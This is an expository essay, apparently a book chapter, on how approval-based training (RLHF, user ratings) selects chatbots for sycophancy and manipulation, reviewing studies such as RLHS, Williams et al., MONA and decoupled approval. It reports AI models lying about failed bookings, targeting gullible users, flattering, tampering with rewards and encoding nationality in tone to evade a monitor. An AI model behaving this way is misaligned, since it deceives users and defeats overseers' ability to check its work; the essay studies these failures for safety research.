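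That contrast suggests how a persuasive answer can do harm even without a false statement that a judge could catch. The judge faced the same problem in both conditions, but being given an argument led it to assess the argument instead of solving the problem.

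## Judging an answer before its consequences are known

A reader who doubts the median function can run it before she votes, but a customer who asks a chatbot which television to buy rates the advice before she owns the television. Her vote therefore depends partly on her forecast of how the purchase will turn out. Most of what she knows about the television comes from the advice itself, so the advice she is rating also shapes that forecast.

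More reading time would help her less than it would have helped the evaluators who had three minutes with a long passage. They could have found the right answer in the passage, but the facts she needs are in a warehouse or depend on what happens over the next two years. The same applies to anyone who asks whether to change jobs or apologize to a friend.

### Two values for one piece of advice

Liang and colleagues set this problem out formally in *RLHS*, the paper in which they trained the shop assistants described earlier. They divide time at a moment $k$. Before it the user talks with the chatbot, and after it she acts and lives with the results. Her utility, meaning how well things go for her, is a sum over the next $N$ steps:

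$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^{t}\, u(w_t, a_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is her action, $u$ is how good that step is by her own preferences, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count less. Let $s$ again be the state of mind the answer leaves her in, and let $EU(w, s)$ be her expected utility if the world is in state $w$ and she acts on $s$.

The foresight value of the advice is this expected utility as the user herself would estimate it:

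$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,EU(w, s)\,]$$

The term $b(\cdot \mid s)$ is her belief about the world, given her state of mind. The hindsight value replaces her belief with that of a world model, a separate predictor with its own information $m$:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P(\cdot \mid m)}\,[\,EU(w, s)\,]$$

The two formulas differ only in whether they use her beliefs about the world or the world model's. Her state of mind $s$ appears in both because the advice affects what she buys. In the foresight value, $s$ also determines what she believes she is buying, so a chatbot can raise this value by making her too optimistic. It can't raise the hindsight value this way if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's information.

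The world model may be wrong about the television. Liang and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer and the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. This seems right for false descriptions, but a chatbot could still earn undeserved reward by steering customers towards products that the world model overrates.

### A television without 8K

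As before, the shop's utility rule gives 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable purchase. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings told her that two did. If this leaves her 95% sure that the cheaper of the two is what she needs, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. The assistant trained with hindsight feedback, which comes from someone who has seen how the purchase turned out, truthfully said that none of the three had 8K.

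| Reply | What she does | Foresight value | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the televisions have 8K (false) | Buys the cheaper of the two | 0.90 | −1 |
| None of them has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a shopper needs a television. One assistant's false claim leads her to believe she has found one, while another assistant answers honestly and she leaves without one. If she rates each conversation as soon as it ends, the first assistant will probably get the higher rating. Her rating at that point is a forecast, and training on it would reinforce the false reply, whereas training on the outcome would reinforce the true one.

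In a second example, the shop sells two suitable televisions, which have 8K and are priced at $1,860 and $1,438. Its table lists no resolution for a third, priced at $1,010. The assistant trained on immediate ratings recommended the $1,010 set, claiming that it "still has an 8K resolution", and the customer bought it. The other assistant recommended the $1,438 set. Buying the $1,438 set scores 1, the $1,860 set would score 0.77, and the $1,010 set scores −1 if it turns out to lack 8K.

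If the customer is 95% sure of whichever reply she gets, both recommendations have a foresight value of about 0.90, because the rule compares a price only with the prices of other suitable products. A real customer would probably be happier with the false reply because she thinks she has saved $428, so the rule understates how attractive a false claim can be.

### Ratings rise while utility falls

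Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, on conversations of this kind, with 10,000 pairs for each task. No people supplied the training feedback. Instead, a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customer and compared two shops for each pair. For hindsight feedback, it also acted as the world model and revealed part of the outcome, such as whether the television had 8K, before the comparison.

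The table shows the results for Llama 2 in the shop, with ratings rescaled from the usual 1 to 5 to the same −1 to 1 range as utility.

| Training method | When the simulated customer gave feedback | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | After seeing a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
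| Direct preference optimization | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization | After seeing a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 is equivalent to 4.94 out of 5. Since no purchase scores below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 of every 100 customers bought something that failed their requirement. With immediate feedback, ratings rose throughout training while utility fell. Ratings and utility also diverged when the researchers trained Llama 3 to recommend restaurants and online courses.

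The world model did not need to be very good. When Llama 2 simulated the outcomes itself, average utility after reinforcement learning was still 0.12. Hindsight feedback also seemed to help outside the shopping task. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can spot made-up answers, Llama 3's accuracy on question answering fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback but was 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

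A language model playing the customer might be easier to mislead than a person, so the simulation could exaggerate the danger. To check this, the researchers had people compare the two shops in ten of the training scenarios, with 30 people for each. The majority preferred the same shop as Llama 3.1 in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority in only 80% of scenarios would still match all ten about 11% of the time. Comparing the model with the majority also leaves out the people who disagreed.

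### What the first rating contained

The more informative evidence about votes comes from a separate experiment with 200 people. Half used a version of Llama 3 trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. Each participant had a shopping requirement, could ask about the required feature and the price, and then decided whether to buy. Participants rated the service straight away. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

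| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so a developer relying on them would have no reason to prefer the assistant that served people far better. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, participants' first ratings also did not correlate significantly with the utility of what they had done.

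The conversation did not change between the two ratings. One group's average fell by 1.09 points only because the buyers had learned a fact about the product, so their first rating must have included a belief about that fact. The other group's average hardly moved, as one would expect if the assistant had told them the truth and the fact did not surprise them. A vote cast straight after reading can therefore be an accurate forecast, but in this experiment its accuracy depended on the assistant's honesty, which the vote was supposed to measure.

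The experiment was small and artificial. It used ten scenarios, and participants spent about five minutes on it and bought nothing with their own money. Someone who had really paid for the wrong television might have reacted more strongly.

It also involved an outcome that one sentence could reveal. The washing machine in the earlier example takes years to show how reliable it is. Liang and colleagues give a limit on how far a comparison of two pieces of advice can be wrong if the evaluator sees the first $N$ steps of the aftermath and ignores the rest:

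$$\text{error} \le \frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(u_{\max} - u_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose that each month with the machine is worth between −1 and 1 to its owner, and that each month counts 90% as much as the one before. Two recommendations can then differ in value by at most 20. With $N = 0$, which Liang and colleagues equate with ordinary RLHF, the error can be as large as 18. It is at most 5.1 after a further 12 months and at most 0.4 after 36. These are worst cases, and the result assumes that people weigh the consequences they have seen correctly, apart from random mistakes.

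### The annotator and the user

An annotator who rates the television advice makes the same sort of forecast as the customer, but unlike him, she knows how big her living room is and whether she cares about films, and she has a reason to get the decision right.

The annotator has a different advantage, which is that the reply isn't flattering him. If a reply assures a woman that she was right to walk out of her sister's wedding, it doesn't change his opinion of himself, but it does change the beliefs and mood that shape her vote. Flattering answers, which researchers call sycophantic, are therefore a test of whether being the person addressed makes a user's vote worse.

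*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on AI replies about personal conflicts. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Some participants received replies that endorsed the user's behaviour and others received replies that disapproved of it. The table gives the estimated effect of endorsement on scales from 1 to 7.

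| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the reply | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply presented as written by an AI or a person | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People who only imagined the dilemma were judging on someone else's behalf, roughly as annotators do, and they too rated the endorsing reply higher. All three effects were smaller for people discussing their own conflicts, perhaps because they had made up their minds long before. But the dilemmas and the form of the conversation also differed, so the experiments don't show whether annotators or users are easier to sway.

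Participants who had read endorsing replies were also less likely to apologize or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute (50%, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving replies). If the forum's verdict was fair, the endorsing replies, which readers rated higher, made them less likely to put things right. Participants often called the endorsing chatbots "objective" or "fair", which suggests they thought their votes were assessments. But nobody followed the friendships and marriages afterwards, so the experiments measure what people intended and don't show how the relationships turned out.

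A vote can also miss much of an answer's effect on the reader. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated a reply lower and trusted it less when it was presented as an AI's work rather than a person's, but it swayed their view of the conflict just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), which used the same measures of rightness and repair, reports a similar result in its title.

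### How much flattery people reward

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues compared replies that approved of the user with replies that disapproved. They included no neutral reply, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as endorsement. Later studies that tested more levels of flattery suggest that more flattery does not always raise ratings.

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people replies at five levels of validation, from criticism to effusive praise. Trust and perceived competence rose with the degree of validation and then fell. A chatbot trained on such ratings would probably learn to flatter readers as much as it could without making them suspicious. This flattery would be harder to notice than effusive praise, and the most trusted level is not necessarily the most accurate.

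Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4 mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy first, two told it to flatter mildly or strongly, and one added nothing. They first tested how often each version gave the right final answer when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong one. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the one with no added instructions 59.6%, the mild flatterer 44.7% and the strong flatterer 8.7%. On neutral questions, without that pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54%.

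Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the ordinary one 4.41. For respect, the accurate version got 3.66 and the strongly flattering version 4.47. Neither flattering version scored significantly better than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of test questions.

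These results come from two separate tasks, so they don't directly show a penalty for accuracy. The policy questions had no right answer, so no participant chose a wrong answer over a correct one. As Naveed and Fain point out, the instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how much it agreed with people, and people may have disliked how the accurate version spoke to them. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's feedback. A language model graded the final drafts, and the scores did not differ significantly between the four groups.

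In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering one was the choice of 54.6%. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. On this evidence, many votes for the flattering chatbot accurately reflected how the conversation felt, but they would mislead a developer who used them as evidence about the advice.

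### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 the problem appeared in a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

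In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

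Before release, OpenAI tried the new model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but there was no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

User approval influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it. The trial users were probably truthful about liking the model, but a test based on liking was poorly suited to detecting that the model was too likeable, because the test had the same bias as the training.

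The episode is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and listed several changes that may have contributed, including the chatbot's memory of past conversations. It said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post gives figures that separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

OpenAI's proposal to weight long-term satisfaction is a step towards hindsight feedback. Long-term satisfaction works as a measure for a television, because the buyer finds out what she has bought. But a man whom a chatbot has talked out of apologizing to a friend may stay satisfied with the advice for years, because he never learns how the friend would have responded.

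### Training on simulated users

Some months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might do. Developers have reasons to want such ratings, since users supply them for free and they reflect what keeps users coming back. In the simulation, a chatbot, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, talked to users played by language models. The researchers trained it on the positive and negative ratings from these conversations, then repeated the cycle.

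Researchers built four settings in which a harmful or false reply could please the user. In one, a chatbot tries to book a trip, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. As in the 8K television example, the user rates the reply before finding out that it is false. In a setting modelled on therapy, users wanted support for habits such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In the other two, it learned to nudge undecided people towards harmful choices and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well in nearly all cases.

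In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users traits that suggested gullibility. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why so few users are enough. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve only of sensible advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. A chatbot that must treat everyone alike gets 98 approvals for sensible advice and 2 for encouragement, so training favours sensible advice. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can get all 100 approvals by giving each group what it approves of. The 98 users who want sensible advice never see the harmful replies, so their votes don't discourage them.

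Williams and colleagues compare users with annotators. A model normally knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's questions and earlier messages reveal a good deal about her, as do those of annotators who talk with the model before rating it.

Mixing in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. The researchers also had another language model remove problematic conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

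The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers instructed them to reward harmful replies, so the results can't show how common such users are in reality. Williams and colleagues answer that a small minority would be enough, and their 2% experiment supports this if the minority can be recognized from what it writes. They also cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as a cautious estimate of the danger, arguing that users are easier to exploit than annotators. A later dispute over how that study trained its chatbots weakens this support.

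The narrow targeting also made the fault hard to find. The model that had learned to exploit 2% of its users scored no worse on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

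## What training selects for when approval is the reward

Nobody told the chatbot in the simulation by Williams and colleagues to look for gullible users, but it learned to treat them differently. A short argument explains how a reward based on approval can have this result, and why it might do so outside a simulation too:

1. A reader's approval comes from her state of mind when she votes.
2. A text can change that state in ways that have nothing to do with the text's quality.
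3. Training makes a chatbot more likely to write whatever earned approval.
4. Training therefore favours texts for what they do to readers, and some of those effects have nothing to do with quality.

This conclusion is about which behaviour training selects for, and it doesn't require the chatbot to want anything. A gardener who saves seed only from her sweetest tomatoes will get sweeter tomatoes, even though the plants have no aims. Researchers often speak of an "incentive" to flatter or mislead. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for the kinds of behaviour that a learning algorithm tends to produce. It is harder to find out whether a trained chatbot also has aims of its own. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a private scratchpad, some of the notes looked like plans to manipulate the user,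 but most only justified whatever the training had rewarded.

### What changes a reader's verdict

Approval comes, almost by definition, from the reader's state of mind. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's "cognitive state" as anything that affects how she evaluates an AI system's actions, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences. Under this definition, every vote comes from such a state, even the vote of a careful reader who has run the code and knows that it fails. This doesn't discredit votes, but it limits the argument to rewards that come from readers, which excludes a chatbot trained only on unit tests.

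The experiments described earlier are evidence that a text can change the reader's state for reasons unrelated to its quality, because convincing wrong answers and endorsing replies both changed what readers believed. A text can also change the standard by which a reader judges, the possibility that most concerns Carroll and colleagues.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob would rate it as −100 if an AI system showed him conspiracy theories. If the system shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates the next ones as +100. The later ratings are sincere, but it seems obvious that they shouldn't count. Suppose the system had instead shown him a difficult novelist whom he disliked at first and came to love. The numbers would be the same, but most people would trust the later ratings more. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the ratings alone may not show which of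 a person's standards is right. This weakens the premise a little, because some changes in a reader are unrelated to quality, but a developer who sees only votes can't always tell which.

The premise is also only that a text *can* have such effects. The conclusion requires that they be common enough in a chatbot's answers, and raise scores enough, for training to strengthen them.

### What training strengthens

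Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They treat the reward model's score $r$ for each answer as given and ask which chatbot would earn the most reward without drifting too far from its starting point. The solution multiplies the probability of every answer by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

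Here $\beta$ is the strength of the training and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects her. The share of agreeing answers changes by

$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}\!\left(g(y),\, e^{\beta r(y)}\right)$$

where the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, is taken over the answers that the chatbot wrote before training. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones, and rarer if they are underrepresented.

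Suppose a user thinks the median of 2, 4, 6 and 9 is 6 and asks the chatbot to confirm it. Before training, the chatbot agrees in 20 of every 100 answers. The scores in the table are invented.

| Scores from the reward model | Agreement before training | After weak training (β = 2) | After stronger training (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing 1.0, correcting 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| Agreeing 0.5, correcting 1.0 | 20% | 8% | 3% |

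The same procedure makes one chatbot flatter users and the other more truthful. How much a chatbot changes also depends on how varied its original answers are. If it is almost certain of the median and nearly always corrects the user, training has very few agreeing answers to strengthen.

Average scores don't always predict whether training will raise or lower agreement. Suppose that corrections always score 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, an unusually persuasive one, scores 2. Agreeing answers then average only 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.5, training lowers agreement from 20% to 19%. With $\beta$ at 2, it raises agreement to 37%, and 86% of the agreeing answers are the persuasive kind. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for the simpler method of writing many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The more candidates there are, the more the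 outcome depends on the highest-scoring answers. A developer who trained gently and found less flattery than before could therefore still get more of it by training harder.

When approval is the reward, training reinforces the features that accompany high scores among the answers the chatbot already writes, whether or not those features caused the scores. For example, if careful answers score well and tend to use bold text, bold text can spread to careless answers too.

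### How the tilt gets into the scores

Training can strengthen a bias towards agreement but doesn't create it, so Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's scores back to the votes. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can teach the reward model to score them differently. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the votes, agreeing answers get a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when their average log odds of winning these comparisons are above zero.

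Agreement can win most of the votes and still get a lower average score from the reward model. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the votes in nine out of ten pairs (log odds 0.41), but in the tenth it makes such an obvious mistake that it wins 1% (log odds −4.60). Agreement then wins 54% of all votes, but its average log odds is −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average. Errors that nearly every reader rejects can therefore outweigh a mild general preference for agreement, while errors that few readers notice don't have this effect.

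To measure how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question without telling it which side to take, and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions with a tilt towards agreement and corrected the user more often on the rest.

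So on most of these questions a signal learned from votes favoured the truth. This seriously qualifies the argument, whose conclusion holds for some prompts and fails for others. Even so, the chatbot agreed with users' mistakes more often overall after full reinforcement learning than before it. The questions also all had known answers, and a reward model may do worse where readers can't easily find out who is right.

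Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour answers that agree with somebody else's mistake because they share the mistaken belief, or because a supportive answer seems kinder even if they don't. If shared belief is the reason, the person who wrote the prompt should be the worst judge of the answers, since she holds the belief it expresses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on votes from the people who wrote the prompts produces more flattery than training on votes from independent annotators. They didn't test this, and the experiments on personal conflicts don't settle it.

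### The missing reader

A defender of RLHF can reasonably object that training selects for certain texts and can't be selecting for effects on readers, because usually nobody reads a chatbot's answers while it trains. A fixed reward model scores them, and it has no mood or beliefs for an answer to change. Training discards an answer that gets a low score, even if it would charm every reader.

Safety researchers recommend something similar, which strengthens the objection. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deals with agents that can influence how a user updates their reward. In its example, an agent on a grid should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing the user corrects the mistake, and standing on certain tiles changes what the agent is rewarded for. An agent that maximizes the reward it will observe does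 best by getting itself rewarded for both rocks and diamonds. One proposed remedy is to have the agent judge future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. A frozen reward model works in much the same way. Within one training run, a chatbot gets no credit for changing anyone's mind, so it is wrong to say that such a run rewards manipulation as it happens.

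A reward model's scores come from people's earlier votes. A comedy club could record how loudly audiences laugh at thousands of jokes, train a program to predict the laughter, and then use the program to choose new jokes in an empty building. The club would still be choosing jokes for their power to make people laugh, as far as the program had captured it. Shapira and colleagues contrast reward models with unit tests. A unit test that favours faulty programs was badly written, but a reward model that favours agreement may be doing what its developers built it to do, and its tilt is a "statistical footprint" of the people who voted. RLHF with a frozen reward model therefore favours texts that resemble those which worked on past readers.

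Freezing also preserves any flaws in those readers' verdicts. On the grid, an agent that protected its original reward function would avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. Carroll and colleagues describe a man called Charlie who uses a therapy chatbot. If the developer trains the chatbot on the preferences Charlie has while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, it will keep encouraging those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

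### Readers who come back

Developers release a chatbot, collect votes on its answers, train a new reward model on those votes and repeat the process. In each round, readers judge answers that past votes have shaped. If readers notice that an argument is misleading, they vote it down, and the next reward model scores it lower. If they don't notice, the argument wins votes and becomes more common. Repeated rounds should therefore remove the mistakes that readers can catch and leave the ones they can't.

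Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) warn in *MONA* that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. Uesato and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated world. They trained a detector that almost never missed when earlier agents interfered with their own rewards. When they used it to penalize an agent during training, the agent learned to interfere through smaller movements that the detector didn't recognize, and it ended up interfering in 84% of episodes.

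Live user ratings shorten the feedback loop, because each version of a model trains on reactions to the previous one. If training counts only the rating that follows each answer, it rewards only the answer's immediate effect. If training adds up ratings over a long conversation or months of use, it can also reward changing the reader's standards. In one example, showing Bob conspiracy theories loses 100 points the first time and earns 100 every time after that, so converting him gives the highest total over more than two occasions. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommender systems that maximize total clicks already have this kind of objective. They also show that, under weak conditions, maximizing live ratings over a long enough period always rewards influencing users. Shortening the period removes some of the rewards for influence but can create others.

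### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues tried to prevent training from rewarding actions for distorting the user's ratings. Their motivating example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. The assistant may learn to make her easier to please, for instance by getting her into the habit of giving high ratings. In ordinary training, the user rates what the assistant has just done, so an action that inflates her rating earns a higher reward.

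Decoupled approval samples two actions at every step instead of one:

1. The algorithm draws an action from the model and carries it out.
2. It independently draws a second action, the query, from the same model in the same situation.
3. It asks the user how good the query would be. The action it carried out may have distorted her rating.
4. It uses the rating to make the query more or less likely. It doesn't adjust the action it carried out.

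The method depends on an assumption about the distortion. Let $\delta(k)$ be the user's honest rating of query $k$, and let $c$ be the amount that the distortion adds. The assumption is that $c$ depends on the action that the algorithm carried out but is the same whatever the user is rating. The average update to the model is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k)\big]$$

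The term $\nabla \log \pi(k)$ is the direction that makes query $k$ more likely. The second part splits into a product because the algorithm draws the action and the query independently. Its last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible queries always add up to 1, so changes that raise some and lower others cancel out on average, leaving only the honest ratings.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the assistant can either answer the user's question, earning a deserved rating of 0.6, or give her a long compliment that deserves 0.2. The compliment also improves her mood so much that she adds 1 to whatever she rates next. The assistant currently does each half the time.

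| What the algorithm learns from | Answering the question | Paying a compliment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest rating | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary training: rating of the action just carried out | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Decoupled approval: average rating as a query | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Ordinary training favors the compliment. Under decoupled approval, the good mood follows half of all actions and raises approval of both queried actions by an average of 0.5, so answering keeps its lead of 0.4.

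Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent observed differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
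|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of each action, not decoupled | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Comparison agent whose feedback couldn't be altered | 6% | 14.8 |

The comparison agent's 6% is the rate at which an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Decoupling brought tampering down to that level, but most of the improvement came earlier, from rating each action on its overall merit instead of adding up later rewards. A previously trained agent supplied the approval, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do it. People may find it hard to rate an action that never took place, since they have to imagine what it would have led to.

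### When the rated text moves the rater

The user in the example rates the query while an earlier compliment still affects her mood. She also has to read the query, which can itself be a compliment. Suppose that reading this compliment adds a further 0.7 to her rating of it and to no other rating. The compliment now averages 1.4 and answering the question still averages 1.1, so decoupled approval would make the assistant give more compliments.

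The distortion in the formula is now $c(k)$, which varies with the query, so it no longer factors out. This leaves an extra reward for any text that moves the person who reads it. This is an inference from the assumption that Uesato and colleagues state, not a result they report. They say the assumption is probably too strong for many real settings and that it fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the rating of queries about that same action.

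Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method might still work if a model rarely chooses such actions. This is plausible when an action must be carried out before it can distort ratings. If the assistant carries out a trick 1% of the time, and doing so adds 0.7 to ratings of that trick, then only one in a hundred queries about the trick will coincide with it. The trick's average rating therefore rises by 0.007, far too little to close a gap of 0.4. But a text that influences raters as they read it gets the full 0.7 every time someone rates it, however rarely the model writes it.

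Uesato and colleagues explain the idea behind their method by imagining a supervisor who approves a description of each action before the agent carries it out, so that the rating comes before any tampering can happen. This order is possible when the agent is pushing blocks around, but not when it is answering in a chat, because the rater has to read the answer to rate it, and reading it is also how it affects her. Decoupling can remove the credit for a generous mood left over from an earlier conversation, which would be useful if a developer trains on users' ratings, but it can't remove the credit for a persuasive answer.

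### Approval one step at a time

The method that Farquhar and colleagues call MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is meant for AI agents that take many steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come later. An agent can therefore learn an early step that looks harmless and prepares the way for a later trick. MONA rewards a step only with

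$$r = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step is likely to be for the rest of the task. The overseer may think hard about the future, consult experts or commission research, but must not look at what the step actually led to.

In one experiment, a language model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only its own summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model reached near-perfect decisions while hardly ever triggering the monitor. It learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and then to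 base its decision on the tone. The MONA model, trained with the same rewards but with no credit passed back from the second step to the first, got about 70% right, the best it could do without using nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then made approval depend on outcomes again. They gave each summary to a frozen model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The model in training soon learned to convey nationality through the sentiment of the summary, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly. Because the reward now depended on how a summary affected its reader, training produced summaries that had the rewarded effect.

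This result puts MONA at odds with the hindsight feedback of Liang and colleagues, which deliberately shows the evaluator how things turned out. Farquhar and colleagues class the problem that hindsight solves as a single-step one and prefer other solutions. Each approach is right for its own case. An AI shop assistant that answers once and falsely promises an 8K screen should lose reward when the customer finds out. But an agent that works for hours, through steps that nobody fully understands, could learn from outcomes how to arrange those outcomes.

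As Farquhar and colleagues say, MONA doesn't help at all with a single answer followed by a vote. In their analysis, the agent still has an incentive to make the rater believe that a step will turn out well, and they give sycophancy as an example of a problem MONA can't fix. They also note that an agent may explain its step to the overseer before she judges it, which makes single-step deception more likely.

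### Manipulating the auditor

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had examined the same idea under an older name in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, and the MONA researchers later confirmed that the two proposals match. He illustrates what it rewards with an employee who believes, each time she writes an email, that the world will end when she presses "send" and that her boss will then judge whether sending it would have been a good idea. She cares about the email's real consequences only as far as her boss can foresee them.

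Byrnes concluded that the method trains an AI system to manipulate the people who audit it. Auditors will reward proposals that come with clear reasons, so the system will supply reasons, which he expects to become more elaborate, then subtly misleading, and finally false wherever the auditors can't check. Auditing is also harder than it seems. Suppose the system is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking a supplier at what temperature its factory tempers the steel for its bolts. An auditor may be able to confirm that the question is sensible, but Byrnes argues that to train the system well, she would have to pick it out of a thousand similar proposals as the one that moves the project forward. If she can't, her ratings will depend on something other than usefulness, and training will select for that instead.

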